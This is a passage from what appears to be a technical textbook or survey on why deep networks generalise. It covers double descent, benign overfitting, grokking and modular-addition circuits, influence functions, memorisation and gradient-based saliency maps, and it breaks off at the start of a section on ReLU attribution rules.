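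Nakkiran and colleagues later found double descent in larger networks of the kinds used in practice, both as the network grew and during a single training run. The peak is easy to miss, because *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that finding it can require testing many closely spaced model sizes under particular experimental settings, and regularisation can flatten it. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989.

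The curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Belkin and colleagues equate capacity with the number of weights. For random forests, which average many decision trees, they first increase the number of leaves per tree and then the number of trees, which is a different kind of change because adding trees smooths the average. Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that for several of these methods the right measure is the effective number of parameters, roughly how freely the fitted predictions can follow the training labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the curve returns to the classical U shape on that axis. Curth and colleagues did not address deep networks, but their criticism seems right for the simpler models. It makes the curve less paradoxical, because a model with 100,000 features and a minimum-norm rule can be less flexible in practice than one with 10,000.

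### When fitting noise does no harm

Benign interpolation is a perfect fit to the training data, noise included, that still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that ordinary bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new data and error on the training data, do little to explain it. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier disagrees with 10 per cent of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on.

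Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when the minimum-norm solution of a linear regression can fit noise harmlessly. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Rank the independent directions of variation by their variances, λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ …, and call the first k strong and the rest weak. The cut-off k is the smallest for which the weak variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them, where n is the number of examples. Up to constants, fitting the noise then adds this much error:

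noise variance × (k/n + n/R), with R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The sums run over the weak directions. If these all have the same variance, R is their number. The fit is benign if there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest single variance, or the minimum-norm solution will lose too much of the real signal.

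With 100 examples, five strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.0001, so the noise does little damage. With only 200 weak directions, it is 0.05 + 0.5, and the damage is substantial. In the first, benign case, the solution fits each example's noise by combining very many weak directions, and a new input is nearly perpendicular to that combination. Nagarajan and Kolter's constructed classifier generalised for the same reason.

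Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish benign fits from tempered ones, where noise clearly harms the prediction but leaves it roughly right, and from catastrophic ones, such as those at the peak of double descent. Their worked example fits a curve to noisy points with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of functions that get wigglier as their degree rises. The polynomial of degree 10 has a mean square of 1/21 on the interval from −1 to 1, compared with 1 for the constant, so it needs a weight about 4.6 times as large to have the same effect. A minimum-norm fit therefore matches as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones sparingly, mostly to reach the noisy points.

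That preference comes from the scale of the polynomials, which is chosen by whoever builds the model. When Lavie and colleagues changed the scale, models with fewer polynomials than data points were unaffected, because they have only one best fit. In larger models, the change could reduce or increase the error.

### Very wide networks

A deep network isn't linear in its weights, but close to its starting weights θ₀ it is approximately so:

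f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient is with respect to the weights. For each input it is a fixed vector, with the same role as (1, 2) in the case solved by hand. With squared loss, gradient descent on this approximation finds the perfect fit that changes the weights least. The predictions depend on the inputs only through the dot products K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), known as the neural tangent kernel.

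*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reviews what theorists have learned from this approximation. It becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, if the starting weights shrink with width in the usual way. Each weight then moves a negligible amount, but so many move that the output changes a great deal. Theorists can calculate how the architecture shapes the bias and accurately predict average test error for such networks. The approximation also reproduces double descent.

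However, this approximation leaves out feature learning. The vectors ∇f(x; θ₀) come from the random starting weights and stay fixed during training, as do the activations of the hidden units. If the leaf network were in this regime, no hidden unit could become a detector of brown spots. The network would have to build its answer from whatever its random units already responded to. Simon and colleagues note that the approximation often overestimates how much data a network needs.

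A reproduction of an experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows two kinds of training in one network. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When its output is multiplied by 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move, which theorists call lazy training. When its output is multiplied by 0.1, the weights grow and line up with the three target directions, which theorists call rich training. So width alone doesn't prevent feature learning, and infinitely wide networks can learn features if the last layer is scaled down further. Lazy training may still describe some practical cases, since recent evidence suggests that the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear.

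### Flat solutions and small weights

For networks that do learn features, one explanation of generalisation is still that the optimiser ends up at flat solutions, where the weights can vary without raising the loss much. These solutions have low sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. PAC-Bayes bounds on test error are tighter when the loss is insensitive to the weights in this way.

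The learning rate limits sharpness. In a direction with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with every step. When gradient descent uses all the training data at each step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues describe this as well established, but they list the question of why flatter solutions sometimes generalise better as open.

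Flatness can't be sufficient for generalisation. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove that for any labels on n inputs that lie on a sphere, even pure noise, there is a flat two-layer ReLU network with at most n hidden units that fits them. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, the network's sharpness is at most 1.003, so gradient descent could stay at that solution at any learning rate below about 1.99.

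Small weights and flatness can also conflict. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports experiments across many architectures, datasets and losses. Below a critical learning rate, the final norm and sharpness barely depended on the rate. Above it, sharpness fell in inverse proportion to the rate while the norm rose roughly linearly. *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), a summary by the paper's own research group, the Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, concludes that neither quantity alone explains generalisation and that the best networks balance the two. This observation doesn't yet explain why a particular balance works.

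### Whether most perfect fits are good anyway

On a rival account, the optimiser contributes little to generalisation. If most randomly drawn sets of weights that fit the training data also generalised, gradient descent would only need to find a typical one. Soudry and colleagues assume instead that most perfect fits generalise badly and that the optimiser leads to a good one.

In the volume account, "most" means most under some distribution over weights, and that distribution favours small weights from the start. In the hand-solved case, suppose we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs on the line w1 + 2w2 = 5. These pairs centre on (1, 2), so their average prediction for the input (2, −1) is 0, the same as with gradient descent. Single draws typically miss 0 by about 2.2, but very few come near 10, the prediction from (5, 0).

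In networks, that distribution may favour simple functions too. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who find a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions, and by Teney and colleagues, who trace the bias to ReLU units. Quite different architectures and training methods also often perform about equally well, which is evidence against crediting one optimiser. But if Adam and gradient descent can reach different solutions on the same data, volume isn't the whole explanation.

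One result explains why large networks are easy to train, not why they generalise, though it looks like support for the volume account. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that extra width gives training more directions in which to escape bad minima, and that bad minima become rarer relative to good ones. They reject the popular picture of a wide network as a lottery in which one lucky subnetwork wins, partly because disturbing the rest of the network can make that subnetwork fail. Reaching a good minimum of the training loss doesn't guarantee generalisation, because a network that has memorised random labels has reached one too.

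### The shape of the data and the order of learning

Liang and colleagues' positive results explain generalisation largely through a property of the data, namely how easily the boundaries of ReLU units can divide it into many small regions. This is easy when the data lie on a sphere, because a unit can cut off a small cap containing a single training point and memorise its label without affecting the others. Near the centre of a ball, every cut leaves many points on both sides, so a unit active there responds to many examples, and the limit on sharpness restricts what it can do. This helps explain why real images are harder for networks to memorise than random noise. Architecture also matters, since without bias terms in the hidden units, generalisation is guaranteed even for points spread evenly over a sphere.

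If the data lie on pieces of dimension m inside a much larger space, Liang and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by roughly n^(−1/(2m+4)) for n training examples, which doesn't depend on the size of the larger space. Experiments on synthetic data agreed with this result. The guarantee is weak, because halving the bound takes 256 times as much data for m = 2 and about 17 million times as much for m = 10. The result covers two-layer networks with squared loss, so it supports an explanation of why image classifiers generalise but doesn't provide one.

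Another explanation is based on what a network learns first. Networks with no nonlinear units clearly learn stronger patterns first, as Simon and colleagues recount from 2014 work by Saxe and colleagues. Suppose such a network represents the strength of a pattern as the product of two weights, a and b, that both start near zero. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both weights grow exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the pattern appears in the data. By the time the weights for one pattern have grown 55-fold, those for a pattern twice as strong have grown about 3,000-fold, so the network learns the stronger pattern almost completely before the weaker one has a noticeable effect.

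Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, so stopping training early can keep them from fitting the noise. But a network trained to a perfect fit has learned the noise too, so the order of learning explains good test results only if what the network learns late is harmless, which depends on the conditions for benign interpolation. Learning simple patterns first also does not prevent shortcuts, because the network would probably learn the photographer's mark before any sign of leaf disease.

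These accounts are compatible, and the evidence supports combining them. The optimiser favours some solutions over others, the architecture determines which functions of the input those solutions compute, and the data determine whether favouring them helps the network generalise. The sphere result is the strongest reason to doubt any explanation that leaves out the data.

### A mechanics of learning

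Simon and colleagues think a unified theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and expect it to predict averages over the training process rather than worst cases. Their evidence includes the solvable models above, the edge of stability, scaling laws, and the finding that quite different image generators can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Their main practical example is a rule for scaling learning rates with network width, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the setting on a large one.

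They list as an open question whether deep networks minimise some precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit the training data, and they say that only highly specific settings have an exact answer.

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post, replies that proponents of learning mechanics make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. It argues that the scaling rule can also be derived from experiments or toy models, and that learning mechanics doesn't aim to recover the algorithm inside any particular network. A commenter answers that the theory's trouble with the largest models suggests it lacks a theory of data. The reviewer objects that generalisation must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. The limit on the theory's aims matters most to someone responsible for one trained network, because even a successful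 theory of average test error wouldn't reveal whether the leaf network uses the leaf.

### Whether simplicity explains the result

Many of these accounts share the claim that training favours a simple function among those that fit the training data perfectly, and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training has some such bias, but ask what supports the claim that simple functions generalise. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem links it to a small generalisation gap wherever the data come from. In the newer accounts, a single function counts as simple because it is smooth or has a low norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and argue that the label "Occam's razor" hides a substantial assumption about the problem.

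Either of the two kinds of simplicity can exist without the other. A class with only three members has low capacity even if each member is a very complicated formula. The functions sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension.

A function's simplicity also depends on how it is written down. Suppose we record the second feature of the hand-solved example in units half the size, so that the training input (1, 2) becomes (1, 4). The smallest weights that fit are now (5/17, 20/17). The input that used to be (2, −1) becomes (2, −2), and its prediction changes from 0 to about −1.8. Choosing the smallest norm doesn't determine which units are right.

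Bartlett and colleagues' regression theorem applies to individual solutions, but only when the inputs vary in the right way. Sterkenburg and colleagues do not dispute local results of this kind. Description-length bounds limit a network's generalisation gap by the length of its description in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. They are a harder test of the objection because they are theorems that hold for any source of independent examples and give a numerical bound for a single network.

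Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that such bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. This is only partly right, because the bound is valid without that assumption, and compressing the network shows how tight it is. But the theorem doesn't depend on simplicity in the ordinary sense. At most 2^K functions can have codes of exactly K bits, so a network with a short code belongs to a small set fixed in advance. The bound would hold just as well if the code gave its shortest strings to very complicated functions. It is essentially the classical result for small classes, with one function in each class.

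The bound is also loose for networks that fit noisy labels, the case that started the puzzle. Suppose 10 per cent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels are changed at random to wrong classes, and a network fits them all. As with fully random labels, the network's description has to contain the information in those changes, which is about 39,000 bits for almost every such set. With δ = 0.05, the bound can't go below about 52 points, while a network that fitted the noise harmlessly could have a gap close to ten points. Description length can therefore be used to show that networks fitted to clean labels generalise, but it can't explain why fitting noise does so little damage.

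The objection therefore stands, but no theory could satisfy it. A training procedure that can fit any labels will also fit random ones, and the gap between its training and test error will then be as large as the error rate of guessing. No guarantee that such a procedure generalises can hold for every source of data, so a complete explanation has to include some fact about the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider where that fact might come from. The claim that the world is simple is too general to explain much, and the success of machine learning can't be both the evidence for it and the thing it explains. People might partly create the regularity when they collect and standardise datasets, although text gathered from the internet involves little of that. They also discuss narrower claims, such as Batterman and Woodward's (2025) argument that natural images share particular statistical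 patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues' results favour these narrower claims, because they found the bias of ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

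## Tracing one network's generalisation to its computation and its training examples

The accounts so far explain what training tends to produce. We can also ask what a particular trained network computes, and which training examples its answers depend on. Researchers have answered the first question most completely for small networks trained on arithmetic tables, where they already know the correct rule and can check whether the network follows it.

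### Fitting first and generalising much later

Most of these networks are transformers, which turn each input symbol into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and combine information from different symbols in a step called attention. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. A network with about 400,000 weights was trained on half of the 9,312 equations and fitted nearly all of that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

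Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking. The network's size, training data and training score were essentially the same at step 10,000 as at step one million, so none of them can explain why it generalised only at the end.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in the training set, removing another 1 per cent increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training entries and new entries rose at about the same time. For some rules, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table.

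### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden ReLU units to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113, so 50 + 100 is 37. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It fitted those early and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then worked out from its weights how it adds.

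The method resembles adding hours on a clock face. Place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly round a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. Then 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 100 is at 318.6. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9, and 37 is at 117.9 degrees. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round k times. The calculation has three steps:

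1. The embedding represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. Attention and the hidden units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a logit that is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the frequencies. For the correct answer, every cosine is cos 0 = 1.

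The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, many wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps away on a circle of 113, which is nearly a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With all five frequencies at equal strength, that answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

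### Testing the recovered algorithm

This description might fit the weights without capturing how the network produces its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested it with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the calculation and measuring the loss. If the description is correct, ten directions in the hidden layer should matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
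|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without those ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Deleting the rest of the hidden layer's output instead roughly halved the loss, so that part was slightly harmful. These results are much stronger evidence that the network adds angles than the periodic patterns in its weights are. Unlike a test score, they also establish that the network's rule works for pairs of numbers nobody has tested, because a rule that adds angles correctly is right for every pair.

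### When the general solution forms

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the restricted loss, calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, and the excluded loss, calculated on the training data with those frequencies removed. A network that has only memorised the training data should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss.

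This pattern lasted until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on rotation for its training examples, although its test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised part disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, describes the memorised solution as noise that hampers the general solution until it disappears.

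So the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. But Nanda and colleagues calculated the two measures using frequencies they identified in the finished network, and they write that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for the solution in networks that never generalised. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on addition modulo 97 with 30 per cent of the training labels wrong. They got only 0.40 per cent of new sums right. Swaroop replaced each hidden unit's weights with perfect waves that kept the weights' dominant frequency and phase, and accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. The procedure supplies the shape of the waves, so the original networks didn't contain a working algorithm, but they did contain most of the information needed to build one. Swaroop also applied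 the procedure to random weights as a control, and concludes that the procedure itself doesn't create the effect.

### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalise late without weight decay or some other regulariser. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why regularisation matters. They define a circuit as an internal mechanism that leads from inputs to logits, and call it efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. The ordinary loss favours larger logits, while weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights, so when a network contains two circuits, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. If one circuit needs a norm of 10 to produce a certain logit and another needs 15, the second incurs more than twice the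 penalty. The network therefore generalises late if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, whereas a general rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues confirmed that, as the training set grew, networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that added by rotation did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the general rule below some critical number of examples.

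From this they predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise without learning anything new, which nobody had reported. They trained networks on the full addition table and then continued on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. As they had also predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They then trained 200 networks on training sets near the critical size, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. A theory fitted only to the known curves would have given no reason to expect either result.

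The account has a gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge. The division network that took a million steps had no weight decay. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. Later work makes it doubtful that one mechanism covers every case:

- Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, relate the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced it in networks for images, language and molecules, and eliminated it for arithmetic.
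- Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes.
- *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a solvable model in which it can occur without weight decay. Near the interpolation threshold, even a model that has learned the right feature can be held back by what it has fitted to irrelevant ones.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network on 75 per cent of the sums modulo 23. They also conclude that weight decay removes the leftovers of memorising, but their test loss fell sharply while the total norm of the weights was still growing. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the norm was already shrinking as the circuit formed, so even for modular addition, a falling norm is not a reliable sign that a network is about to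 generalise.

He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of them. The frequency that starts out strong and has well-aligned input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. A single unit then gives a noisy estimate of the sum, but in a wide network the errors largely cancel. In their idealised version, the only false peaks left are at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at a + b. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), it is still not fully understood why training produces such waves from the data.

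### Different algorithms for the same task

A small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both inputs equal attention. The first added angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. The second averaged the two points on the circle and worked out the answer from the direction of the midpoint, which they call the Pizza algorithm. Its logits are

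|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and has no clear direction. The network compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Both networks had circular embeddings, so an investigator who expected the Clock and checked only for those could have mistaken the Pizza for it.

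McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each hidden unit is active only when the answer belongs to a certain set of candidates, and the network combines many such sets until one answer stands out. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, which their experiments confirmed. This unifies the results at a coarser level, but the two networks still make different errors when reduced to one circle.

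They also cite, as a warning, two conflicting explanations of how networks combine permutations. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. Another team studied networks trained under identical conditions, found a mechanism based on subsets of permutations, and rejected the first explanation.

The choice of mathematical tools can also mislead. Earlier work had concluded that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, reordered the numbers modulo 113 as powers of 3, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents: 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 17 modulo 113. After this reordering, only four frequencies stood out, and the number of hidden units responding mainly to one frequency rose from none to 496 of 512. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that a network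 given only arbitrary symbols can't distinguish multiplication from addition. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80 per cent of training runs, but inferred it from patterns in the weights and activations and didn't confirm it by ablation.

### How far this has gone in language models

Simon and colleagues compare this reading of individual networks, called mechanistic interpretability, to biology, and their own theory of training to physics. The labour involved and the need for a known answer still limit where it can be used. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one layer and one task. Researchers have identified circuits for particular behaviours in language models. Varma and colleagues cite one explanation that attributes an abrupt change during training to induction heads, attention components that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current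 token and copying what came next.

Delayed generalisation is harder to define in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most of them see each text about once, so there is no long period after a perfect fit. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) works around this by splitting grammatical test items according to the model's exposure to related text. In models of 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy rose first on the split that stands in for training data for five grammatical phenomena. This delay is similar to grokking, but it does not show that the mechanism is the same.

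### Which training examples a prediction depends on

The other way to explain a prediction is to ask how it would change if a training example had been left out. Retraining without the example answers this directly but takes one training run per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts an older statistical method to estimate the answer from the trained network.

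Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss R over n examples. Now add to R the loss L on one example z, multiplied by a small number ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ. At the old minimum the gradient of R was zero, and at the new one it is about HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. The total gradient must again be zero, so HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and

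Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive result means that deleting z would make the test prediction worse.

We can check the estimate on a model that predicts the same number, its single weight w, for every input. With the loss ½(w − y)² and the targets 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best w is the mean, 4. H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting that example changes w by −6/4, to 2.5. Retraining gives 2. The estimated change is (n − 1)/n times the true change, a difference that would hardly matter with 50,000 examples.

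### Why the estimate is fragile in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, around which the loss curves upward in every direction. An over-parameterised model breaks this assumption. For the two-weight model with the single example (1, 2), H has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small number to the diagonal of H, but then the influence depends partly on that number. For the small Inception network with 1.65 million weights, H would also have about 2.7 trillion entries, so estimators have to approximate its inverse.

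Retraining is also a poor standard of comparison, because two runs on the same data with different random starting weights can differ more than two runs that differ by one example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates depend strongly on the network's depth and width and on weight decay. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the formula gives a reasonably good estimate of something else, roughly how the present network would change if training continued with less weight on the example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. This is useful to know, but it differs from how the network would have turned out without the example.

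Later estimators change either the quantity being estimated or the way it is approximated. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the network as linear in its weights near the end of training, as the neural tangent kernel does near the start. It uses a random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, applies a version of the influence formula to these lists, and averages over several trained networks to reduce the effect of chance. With lists of 1,000 numbers, the matrix to invert has a million entries rather than trillions. Park and colleagues tested the scores by training networks on random subsets of the data and checking whether the scores predicted those networks' outputs. Each subset leaves out many examples at once, which has a larger and more easily measured effect than removing one.

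Simon and colleagues list data attribution as a practical use of deep learning theory, and researchers have applied it to larger models than those whose computation they have fully worked out. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximate Hessian and searching only part of the training text. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output rather than its exact words. In 2024, Chang and colleagues traced facts in a model with 8 billion weights back through a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. The passages that most influenced an answer often did not state the fact. Nobody can check these scores by repeatedly retraining models of this size, so they are better treated as leads to investigate than as measurements.

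### Rare examples that are worth memorising

In modular addition, He and colleagues found that memorising a pair helps only with the same pair in reverse order, so memorising contributes almost nothing to generalisation. Memorising can be more useful for photographs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined the memorisation score of a training example as the probability that a network gets it right when trained with it, minus that probability when trained without it. An example that networks get right 90 per cent of the time when trained with it and 20 per cent when trained without it scores 0.7. The influence of a training example on a test example is the difference that including the training example makes to the probability that a network gets the test example right.

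They estimated both by training thousands of networks on random 70 per cent subsets of the data, so that each example was present in some runs and absent from others. They then looked for pairs of one training and one test example in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, had 1,015 such pairs, involving about 8.9 per cent of the test images. ImageNet had 1,641, involving about 2.9 per cent. The two images in a pair usually looked alike and were unusual for their class. Removing the 964 CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random ones.

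Interpolation therefore has a benefit that the theory of benign fitting doesn't cover. If only one training picture shows a rare kind of object, a network has to fit that picture's label to classify similar pictures correctly, but during training nothing distinguishes that picture from a mislabelled one. A training procedure that prevented memorisation would fit fewer labelling errors but do worse on rare cases. The effect is modest, though, because most test images didn't depend on a single training image in this way.

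A network can learn the wrong thing even when its training examples have low memorisation scores. The fruit growers' cooperative had about 800 training pictures with the photographer's mark. Deleting any one would change almost nothing, because the others contain the same mark, so each picture's memorisation score and influence would be close to zero. Deleting all 800 would also remove every diseased leaf. To separate the mark from the disease, the cooperative would need to look inside the pictures, or find some that show one without the other.

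## Making a saliency map from gradients and activations

A saliency map of one picture might reveal the photographer's mark, which influence scores for single training pictures would miss. The simplest maps use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation used in training to find gradients for the weights, can also find this gradient.

### From a picture to a map

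The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of one class.
2. Run the network on the picture and record which ReLU units are active.
3. Give the chosen output the value 1 and every other output 0, then pass these values back to the pixels, multiplying by the weights on the way.
4. Combine the results for red, green and blue into one number per pixel.
5. Scale the numbers to a range of brightness or colour.

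The first choice can affect whether a pixel appears. In the textbook's toy case, the probabilities were 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Suppose that brightening pixel A lowers the cat's logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, while brightening pixel B raises all three logits at a rate of 1.

| Output to explain | Gradient for pixel A | Gradient for pixel B |
|---|---|---|
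| Chicken logit | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken probability | 0.14 | 0 |
| Chicken logit minus cat logit | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken logit minus dog logit | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of a class's probability is that probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. For pixel A this is 0.69 × (0 + 0.21), or about 0.14. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allow either the logit or the probability in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. With two classes, as in the leaf network, the gradient of the probability is a multiple of the gradient of the difference between the logits, so maps made from these two gradients look the same after scaling.

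*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two classes by making a map for each, scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, and subtracting one from the other. The scaling removes any difference in overall strength, so a class whose logit barely responds to the picture counts as much as one whose logit responds strongly.

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient among the three channels. A pixel with red, green and blue gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.9, and the map no longer shows that more green would lower the score. Whether the sign is worth keeping depends on the images. The digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues point out that in photographs, the gradient would be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background,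 although both are evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet.

Scaling matters because a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel has a hundred times the typical value, a typical pixel appears at 1 per cent brightness on a linear scale and the map looks black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. Scaling each map by its own maximum also hides how strong the response was, so an image whose pixels barely affect the score can produce as bright a map as one whose pixels affect it greatly.

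### What the plain gradient measures

Close to a given picture I₀, a network's class score is approximately linear:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of their entries in w, which measure sensitivity only near this one picture.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the expectation that the most sensitive pixels lie on the object by using saliency maps to locate objects. The brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map served as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30 per cent as samples of the background's, and a segmentation program used these samples to outline the object. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a good result for a network trained on class labels without object locations.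 It is evidence that sensitive pixels tend to lie on or near the object, but a network can be sensitive to an object and still depend on something else in the picture.

### Changing the rule at each ReLU

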